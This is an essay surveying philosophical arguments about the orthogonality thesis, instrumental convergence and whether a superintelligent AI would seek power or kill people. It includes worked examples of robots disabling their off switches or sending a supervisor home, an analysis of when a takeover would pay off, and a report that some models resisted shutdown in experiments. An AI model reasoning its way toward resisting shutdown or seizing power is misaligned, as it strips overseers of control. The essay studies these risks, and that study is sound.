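Many people find it hard to believe that a mind far wiser than ours would be indifferent to right and wrong. They argue that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them, as it would the laws of physics, and then act on them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström lists three conditions that this requires. There must be moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act accordingly. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute every part of it. He is sceptical of it, but accepts that if all three conditions held, the paperclip maximiser would probably give up its goal.

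The requirement that knowledge leads to action is especially demanding. Häggström observes that an AI whose only goal was to win at Go could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and that its reaction might be "so what".

Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if moral truths motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty such understanding takes. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that he also supposes a superintelligence could have final goals so stable and overwhelming that nothing would dislodge them. But someone who thinks that moral knowledge always overrides other motives will deny that such goals are possible. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, which seems right if those truths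 would motivate every intelligent mind regardless of its design.

The dispute could easily become one about the word "intelligent". Arbital avoids this by focusing on what an agent can do. If an agent can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, refusing to call it intelligent because its goals are unreasonable makes no practical difference. The objection is reassuring only if a mind without moral motivation would be worse at engineering or strategy, and it is hard to see why it would be, since plenty of able people have done terrible things.

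*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's worry that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Education probably does make many people kinder, but it may do so by giving them new facts about things they already cared about. Someone who is already against causing pain may stop boiling lobsters alive after learning that lobsters can feel pain. An AI without that concern could learn the same fact and not change its behavior.

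Even if a superintelligence discovered morality and obeyed it, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considered what would happen if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. An AI that followed it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed that we keep the Milky Way and let the AI have the other galaxies.

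### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises: a superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped our control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The second premise, called the orthogonality thesis, is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has supplied. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

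Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is. A chess program is even more limited than the soldier, because it deals only with the board. It becomes dangerous only if it can reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth it. They imagine an improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear AI suppose that it might think of killing all humans to improve its chances, but never that it might think some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon can't find a principled reason for the difference.

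Häggström replies that a superintelligence could think both thoughts, but that thinking a thought doesn't mean accepting it. It could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, and would be intelligent enough to reject it. Whether it would accept that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, as long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means something objective, we are back to the question of moral truth.

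He also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and switching would normally produce fewer. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

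There are exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a general who realises that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. This supports their argument less than they suggest, because she changes her means and keeps her end. Their observation that people sometimes revise even their deepest aims supports it better. A man brought up to count grains of sand might well give it up, but he would probably also want company, comfort and the respect of others. He could judge sand-counting by those other wants, whereas an agent with only one final goal would have nothing to judge that goal by.

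Häggström's reply therefore works best for an AI with a single fixed goal. He admits his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. An AI with many loosely held values might change a lot on reflection, as people do, and we might not be able to predict how. Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

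### The Obliqueness Thesis

Jessica Taylor, who writes on the theory of AI, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that goals usually change as intelligence grows. She criticises what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of orthogonality, the claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal needn't be any more complicated or awkward to design than the goal itself requires. She also rejects the opposite view, that all minds would converge on the same goals as they became more intelligent. She calls the relationship oblique because she thinks goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fully determined by it.

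One of Taylor's arguments is about the concepts an agent uses to express its goals. Suppose a man's main aim is to please the ghosts of his ancestors, and he then learns that ghosts don't exist. He might decide to honour his ancestors' memory, live as they would have wished, or drop the aim altogether. His old goal doesn't determine which he should do. Taylor expects a superintelligence to go through many such changes as it comes to understand the world better. Even "paperclip" is a concept suited to roughly human-level minds, and it may seem arbitrary to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

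She also argues that less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, which more intelligent ones make consistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a pound for each swap, we can start them with tea and sell them juice, then coffee, then tea again. They end up with the same drink and three pounds poorer. A cleverer agent would notice and change its preferences. Tarsney doubts the popular conclusion that any sufficiently optimised agent must end up maximising a single utility function. But it is enough for Taylor's purpose if intelligence puts some pressure on preferences.

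These arguments are good evidence against statistical independence. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that such minds are possible, though Taylor thinks some goals may be incompatible with a realistic picture of the world. She guesses, very roughly, that values are within three degrees of parallel to intelligence, but she isn't sure what this number measures.

Her arguments also give no reason to expect that the changes would favour us. An agent can make its preferences perfectly consistent without caring about anyone. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that aligning AI matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. Häggström develops a similar idea that he credits to Armstrong. An AI's goals might settle in one of several places depending on where they start, as rain runs into different valleys depending on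 where it falls. Developers would then have to find out which of these outcomes were good for people and choose a starting point that led to one of them.

If the orthogonality thesis is false, the result might be even worse for us. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, thought its author was far too confident in the thesis, but added that most plausible ways for it to fail would be bad for us. He thought AIs were more likely to be unable to hold human values than to be unable to pursue paperclips. A powerful AI might be able to keep only certain kinds of goals as it reflected on itself, perhaps simple ones about its own sensory data, and human-friendly goals might not be among them.

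### Do intelligent agents need values to see what is relevant?

Heylighen's objection is more fundamental. He doubts that an agent like the workshop planner could cope outside the workshop, and he appeals to the frame problem, an old problem in AI of how a system can tell which of countless facts and possibilities are relevant. In chess, he says, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all to find the best. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions, and in the real world there is no limit to what could happen next.

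Living things cope with the many possibilities they face because their values direct their attention. An animal looks for food and danger and ignores most of what is in front of it. Heylighen thinks the values that language models absorb from human writing act as a similar filter, so he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to these models. A machine that evaluated everything by its effect on paperclip production would lack this filter and would have too many possibilities to consider.

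Chess itself is a problem for this argument, because programs play it far better than people without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. Müller and Cannon count AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, among the game-playing systems that are already superintelligent. Its makers gave it the rules and a reward for winning. After many games, it could estimate which moves were worth exploring and who was likely to win from a given position, so it could ignore most moves and stop looking ahead long before the end of the game. Considering only the three most promising options at each move, instead of 30, reduces the number of eight-move sequences from about 656 billion to 6,561.

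AlphaZero therefore has something like the filter that Heylighen says intelligence needs, but it learned that filter by training to win, without human examples or ethics. If its makers had rewarded it for losing, it would have learned to notice different moves. This fits the orthogonality thesis, but it also shows that the workshop planner was too simple an example. We couldn't give a trained AlphaZero a new goal by changing one line. We would have to retrain it, because much of its skill consists of judgements about what helps it win.

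Heylighen accepts that more computing power brings large gains in chess, theorem proving and coding, where the problems are well structured, but he thinks it helps much less with societies, markets and the weather. This distinction fairly limits what we can infer from game programs. AlphaZero could play huge numbers of games because a computer can apply the rules and tell who won, but nobody can rerun an economy thousands of times to see which policies work. An AI that acts in the wider world may have to learn what is relevant largely from human experience.

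It still wouldn't follow that the AI must share human aims. A burglar and a detective looking at the same house will notice the open window, the dog and the neighbour who is always at home. They have the same evolved senses and probably grew up with the same stories, but they use what they notice for opposite purposes. Heylighen also thinks that an AI obsessed with one goal would be too inflexible to be very intelligent. But as Arbital points out, an agent can do science without being curious for its own sake, as long as it realises that what it learns could be useful for making paperclips.

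Heylighen's best evidence comes from existing AI. He says a chatbot asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never propose using human bodies as raw material, because it chooses each step by how plausibly it continues the text, and human writing makes that step absurd. He is probably right about an ordinary request to an ordinary chatbot. This counts against the claim that the AIs we build will have arbitrary goals, though how far we can trust values learned from human writing depends on the details of training. But language models no longer learn only from human text. They also learn through reinforcement learning, which can reinforce steps that no human author would have found plausible. The more a model learns this way, the more the task will determine what it treats as relevant, as it did for AlphaZero.

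## Reasons to seek survival and power without an instinct for them

Instrumental convergence is the main objection to premise 4, the claim that only evolved drives would lead an AI to harm people of its own accord. Tarsney names two main advocates of the idea, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. Omohundro's title is a little misleading, because his "drives" are instrumental goals. Both expected an AI to protect itself, keep its final goals unchanged, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wanted. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips will make none if it is shut down, fewer if someone reprograms it to make needles, and more if it gets more wire. Later writers often group these goals under the term "power", meaning roughly the ability to influence what happens.

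Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, he said, "it will derive this goal."

Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like this. If you ask someone to get you a coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them. But they do look before crossing the road, which is all that Hinton's statement about survival requires. They go no further, partly because they want many things besides your coffee and partly because they couldn't take over the world if they tried. An AI might not have those other wants, and it might be able to take over.

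Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects the idea that survival could be a subgoal. He thinks a system that really cared about anything would care about existing first and about our tasks second. He may be right about caring, but an AI could work out that it needs to stay switched on, and act on that, without caring in his sense.

### The coffee robot and its brakes

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of an argument between several well-known researchers in the comments on LeCun's 2019 Facebook post of the Scientific American article. Stuart Russell described an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had put in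 no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and called the result "a simple mathematical observation". He was right about the mathematics, but a tiny chance of being switched off is enough to justify pressing the button only because pressing it carries no penalty.

LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and we can turn it off.
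2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

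He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. Such a car would kill people, but why would anyone build one?

Zador added that killing people would rarely be the best plan. If the robot weren't omnipotent, people might retaliate, and if it were, it could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid building a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador's point is a reason to think killing is less likely, but people still couldn't correct a machine protected by the force field.

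LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. If they weren't, he reasoned, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. But power may be of little use to an orangutan, and it probably can't plan a long campaign to get it. An instrumental goal can be very strong if the final goal depends on it. For example, a diabetic has no instinct to seek insulin but will go to great lengths to get it in order to stay alive.

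LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that the company had therefore put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company noticed the bad effects and corrected them. The example partly supports both men, since clever people did choose a bad objective and were able to change it. But Russell's worry is about systems that would plan to prevent such a change, which Facebook's software did not do.

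LeCun thought both sides might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something that was badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

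Bengio also interpreted a remark by Russell as meaning that defensive robots could make things worse, since they would be armed and might be misaligned themselves. LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with authority only over AI. His answer depends on the designers having made the police robots behave as intended, which they failed to do with the first robot.

Part of LeCun's case rested on the technology of 2019. He pointed out that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. Companies now deploy agents that plan and act over many steps, so this part of his case is much less reassuring than it was.

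### What it takes to make a robot leave its switch alone

A numerical example makes LeCun's brakes easier to judge. Suppose a robot has a ten-hour job clearing a warehouse. It scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. Disabling the switch guarantees that it will finish, but the effort reduces its score by 0.01, to 0.99. A robot that maximises its expected score will disable the switch.

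We can change its choice in several ways:

| The robot's goal | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the warehouse | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.15 for disabling the switch | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Do the next half-hour's work, then wait for a new goal | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Clear the warehouse unless someone switches it off | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the second row, any penalty above 0.09 is enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch. But if the robot starts behaving oddly and the chance of a shutdown rises to 30%, leaving the switch alone scores only 0.70, and the robot will disable it despite the penalty of 0.15. The penalty fails just when people most want to use the switch. It also fails if the robot expects to get caught less than 60% of the time, because the expected penalty is then below 0.09. The robot may also find a method that the penalty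 doesn't cover. If persuading its supervisor to go home early takes 0.01 off its score but reduces the chance of a shutdown to 2%, it scores 0.97.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for the website Human Progress, proposes a stricter rule under which any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. This is better than a fixed penalty because it works no matter how likely a shutdown is. But designers would still have to define resistance, and it isn't obvious whether sending the supervisor home would count as resistance.

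The time limit in the third row works because someone is unlikely to switch the robot off in any given half-hour. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten hours, the chance is about 0.5%, so the robot expects to lose less by leaving the switch alone than by disabling it. But if the supervisor is walking towards the switch, and the chance in the next half-hour is 50%, the robot scores 0.50 by leaving the switch alone and 0.99 by disabling it. LeCun's first reply has the same weakness, because Russell's robot does its harm before it delivers the coffee. People also want AI to do jobs that take months. They could divide these jobs into short tasks, but the program that keeps track of the whole job would then have the long-term goal.

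In the last row, the robot counts a shutdown as a success, so it gains nothing by preventing one and may gain something by causing one. If clearing the warehouse takes effort worth 0.05, the robot does better by provoking someone into switching it off in the first minute. It also has no reason to keep the switch working. If a shortcut through the warehouse saves a little effort but also cuts the switch's cable, the robot will take it.

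Russell proposed that machines no longer be given fixed objectives. He wanted them to be uncertain about what people value and to avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. In the warehouse example, the robot would treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that finishing the job might do harm. Suppose it believes that people will switch it off only if finishing would do harm, which it scores as −1. Leaving the switch alone still scores 0.90. Disabling it scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.01, or 0.79, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone and keep it working. But this result depends on how well the robot expects people to use the switch. If it expects fewer than 45% of shutdowns to prevent harm, and the rest only to stop useful work, it will disable the switch.

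LeCun was therefore right that a machine with a goal won't necessarily resist being switched off. But each of the safeguards he called "simple terms in the objective" can fail in ways that a capable machine might discover before its designers do. Developers of language models also can't be sure that training has produced the safeguard they intended, because they don't write the model's goals directly.

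### Counting the goals that favour survival

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically when the Facebook debate took place. He later complained that the debate was badly confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, he wrote that the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that an AI would learn to seek power.

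Turner and four colleagues published an answer in 2021, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, and a toy case shows its main idea. An agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can enter any one of them and stay there. Suppose we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random, one to shutdown and one to each room. Shutdown gets the 4 in only six of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, although it gets no reward for survival itself.

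The full theorem covers agents that move between any finite number of states, collecting a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in that state, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get from that state onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence. If each reward in the toy case is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the hall has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the best of three rewards, and shutdown has a power of 1/2.

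*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the result in terms of reshuffling the rewards. Suppose the possible futures from one state include a copy of those from another, apart from the labels. Then at least as many shuffles make the first state more powerful as make the second more powerful. If the two states also lead to regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, then at least as many shuffles make it best to enter the first state as make it best to enter the second.

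This is a theorem about the best plan for a given set of rewards. It doesn't cover which rewards developers will use, or whether training on those rewards produces an AI that plans to maximise them. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that the best plans would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If we put ten sheep-counting states behind the first door of our toy case, the highest of the 13 rewards will lie in Dreamland in ten shuffles out of 13, so most agents will choose to go there. That result seems implausible, because a sensible agent would presumably regard the sheep-counting states as much alike. But then we can't treat every state as equally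 likely to have the highest reward, so the count of agents that avoid shutdown is unreliable too.

An AI that stays switched on can bring about more kinds of outcome than one that is off, as defenders of the theorem could point out. But this matters only if the AI's goals favor some of those outcomes over others. To know whether they do, we would need to know something about its goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

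Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal of some kind. But his genes and upbringing made such values unlikely, so it isn't just luck that he doesn't rob old ladies. He expects a superintelligence with reasonable, if imperfect, training to avoid terrible values in a similar way.

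The example of the old lady shows that counting shuffles is a poor way to estimate what an agent will do. It is less helpful for predicting how AI will turn out, because an AI has no genes and a very different upbringing. The criticism also doesn't apply to Russell's robot, which presses the button even though its goal is exactly the one its owner gave it, not one chosen at random.

### What an agent with random desires would choose

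In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. He argues that a superintelligence making a single choice between two acts is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would bring it resources. For example, it might want to calculate the digits of π and not want to stop to acquire anything.

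Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value is an average over its possible results, so it tends to be middling, whereas a certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. She is also more likely to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose five prizes appear, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a four-fifths chance that she will wait on the first day.

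Sia's third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires so that she will choose the first prize. Two of the three possible results come from keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be the best, she keeps them two times out of three.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't being irrational about means and ends, because once the goal is gone, the agent is no longer failing to pursue anything it wants. This may well be correct about the moment of change. But an agent usually has to decide beforehand whether to let someone retrain it. It still has the old goal then, and if it chooses by expected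 results, it will count the retraining as a loss.

Gallow warns that a preference for having more choices is not the same as a preference for survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play. The example is valid but unusual, because playing safe normally leaves us with more choices. A bias towards more choices would therefore usually favour staying alive.

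It is also easy to read too much into his result about pairs of acts. In the game with five prizes, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, yet four of the five plans begin with waiting. Similarly, no single plan that begins with building a factory need be more likely than any other plan. But if nine-tenths of Sia's plans begin that way, she will probably build a factory, unless those plans leave much more to chance. Whether random desires make Sia likely to seek resources therefore depends on how many plans the resources make possible, and Gallow's general result doesn't establish that.

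Tarsney reaches a more positive conclusion by defining power narrowly. In the simplest of his four definitions, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about everything it could from the other position, and something more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the simplest definition, because an agent that is still running can usually either do nothing, as a switched-off agent would, or do something else.

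Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions mainly because they let the agent care about different things. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so it never minds having an extra option. Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how she reaches an outcome, including whether she had to build a factory on the way. Language models seem to have preferences about their own conduct, since developers train them to refuse certain actions, so Tarsney's agent is less realistic in this respect. Tarsney admits that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might not seek it.

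Even for his own kind of agent, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome, valuing it at 0 and the others at 1, prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Most real choices involve a trade-off like this.

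### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He gives himself as an example of someone who finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it and doesn't want to rule the world.

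Bostrom moves in a single sentence from the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Gallow objects to this step. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if the only goal of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent AI, is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would only delay the milk.

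Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would accept these drawbacks because they would be much smaller for it. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about its desires. His reply holds for effort and boredom, but not for the risk of failure. Suppose the warehouse robot's attempts to disable its switch fail one time in five, and a failed attempt gets it switched off. Trying scores 0.8 − 0.01, or 0.79, which is worse than the 0.90 it gets by leaving the switch alone. If a more capable robot with the same goal fails only one time in fifty, trying scores 0.97. An AI could therefore become dangerous by becoming more competent, without any change in what it wants.

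The step to catastrophe depends more on the AI's other values. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. He accepts that AI will probably be misaligned to some degree, but a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would not threaten humanity. A dangerous system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything people stood to lose.

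Thorstad doubts that language models will go so badly wrong, because they understand moral instructions well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example he took from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do while working on a long task of its own. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although people disagree about why.

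How much power an agent could gain also matters. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about outcomes could not be in a better position, whichever outcomes it prefers, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Lesser forms of power are hard to compare because they involve trade-offs, which mostly disappear when power is near-absolute. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close and trying is usually dangerous.

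Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an agent and a failed one 0. If the agent can expect 0.9 by living peacefully with everyone else, it should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can expect only 0.2, any chance above 20% is enough. An AI that already gets most of what it wants therefore has much less reason to risk a takeover, even if it cares nothing for people. But this protection disappears as its chance of success approaches certainty.

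Thorstad may well be right that most people would turn down world domination, but hardly anyone has ever had a realistic chance of it. Their lack of interest is therefore only limited evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. But an AI that sought power would be likely to disempower people if it and they wanted incompatible things and neither would give way. Tarsney leaves open how often such conflicts would arise, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

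Gallow points out that even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she may still be unlikely to do it. This is a good reply to Bostrom's statement that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. It is less reassuring about whether we should build one, because a risk well below 50% can still be far too high. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

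### Do only evolved creatures have lasting goals?

Boudry tries to defend the evolutionary argument by applying it to goals themselves. He accepts that an agent determined to secure some outcome would have reasons to protect itself. But he thinks that goals that persist in every context are characteristic of evolved creatures. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction always and everywhere, so animals can't stop wanting to stay alive when a task is over. We also evolved to resist anyone who tries to change our goals for their own benefit. He says that people who assume a machine would do the same are projecting their own nature onto it.

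His main example is a chess program, which won't resist being switched off even when it is one move from checkmate. This is a fair reply to the claim that having a goal is enough to produce self-preservation. But the program would be just as passive if its goal were to win every game for the next thousand years, because it deals only with the board. Its passivity is therefore weak evidence about how an agent that can read its operator's emails and run commands on a computer would behave.

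An agent can also have a reason to resist shutdown when its goal is short-term. Russell's robot has no goal beyond delivering the coffee, but it still has a reason to stop anyone who might interrupt it on the way. The length of a goal mainly affects how much an agent would do to achieve it. Building a power station is hardly worthwhile for fetching one cup of coffee, but it might be for keeping a city supplied with coffee for a century.

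Boudry recommends that developers make every goal conditional and limited in time, so that the AI pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. He adds that designing an AI to resist its own maker would be foolish. This advice is sensible, and the warehouse example shows that such limits can change what a machine chooses. But, like Heylighen's guardrails, the limits would be unnecessary if AI were harmless simply because it didn't evolve.

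People also have reasons to give AI lasting goals. A company might want an agent to keep its website online for years, through staff changes and attacks by hackers, without asking for new instructions each time. The agent would then have a lasting goal that came from the company rather than from natural selection.

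## Whether an AI with power would kill people or spare them

An AI could take control of the world and leave everyone alive, so instrumental reasons to seek power wouldn't be enough to explain why it would kill people or let them die. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would have good reasons to kill us and almost certainly no reason to spare us. Some researchers who also take the danger of an AI takeover seriously think many people, perhaps most, would survive one.

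### The gorilla comparison

Stuart Russell calls the danger the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people are more intelligent, so what happens to gorillas depends mostly on what people decide. A superintelligence might put us in the same position.

In his Human Progress essay, Boudry objects that such comparisons project evolved motives onto machines. He says the same of comparisons with the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, and of the writer Noah Smith's expectation that AI will keep us as "well-cared-for pets". He asks why an AI would want to dominate the world, let alone keep pets.

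Boudry is right about the motives. People hunt gorillas for meat, clear their forests for farms and pay to protect the animals, and the motives for all of this go back to natural selection in one way or another. An AI might have none of them, so we can't tell from how people have treated gorillas whether it would treat us well or badly.

But his objection doesn't refute the point about power. A gorilla loses its forest whether people clear it for farmland, timber or metal ore. Hardly any of those people want to dominate gorillas, and the gorilla's strength doesn't help it.

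The comparison with gorillas is also inexact. People design AI and can try to influence what it wants, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. But people might also build a second superintelligence, which could give the first a reason to kill them as a precaution. Humans have no such reason to kill gorillas, which can't build a rival to humanity. Gorillas also still exist, so they are a better example of a species that has lost control of its future than of one that has died out.

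### Reasons to kill

Soares sets out the basic case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the energy stored in living things. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. He argues that the AI would take this energy as well as the much larger supply in space, as long as harvesting living things yielded more energy than it used. That is correct for an indifferent AI, but by his figures it could get the same energy by collecting sunlight over the same area for about ten days.

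An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze.

The AI might also kill people to protect itself, since humans who had built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all. But an AI with complete control could instead seize the factories that make advanced computer chips, or assign guards to watch people. One commenter on the post argued that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person fed.

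Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks that people would pose a negligible danger to a very powerful AI. A weaker one might kill most people because that was the easiest way to win, or might make threats and carry them out. Self-protection is therefore a stronger reason to kill people for an AI barely capable of a takeover than for one that could manage it easily.

Industry could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat. World energy use is now about 20 trillion watts, roughly one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If energy use doubled every year, it would match that sunlight in about 13 years. The heat a planet gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so on a simple estimate, twice as much heat would raise the average temperature from about 15°C to 70°C. Christiano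 thinks climate damage is more important and more plausible than a shell around the Sun.

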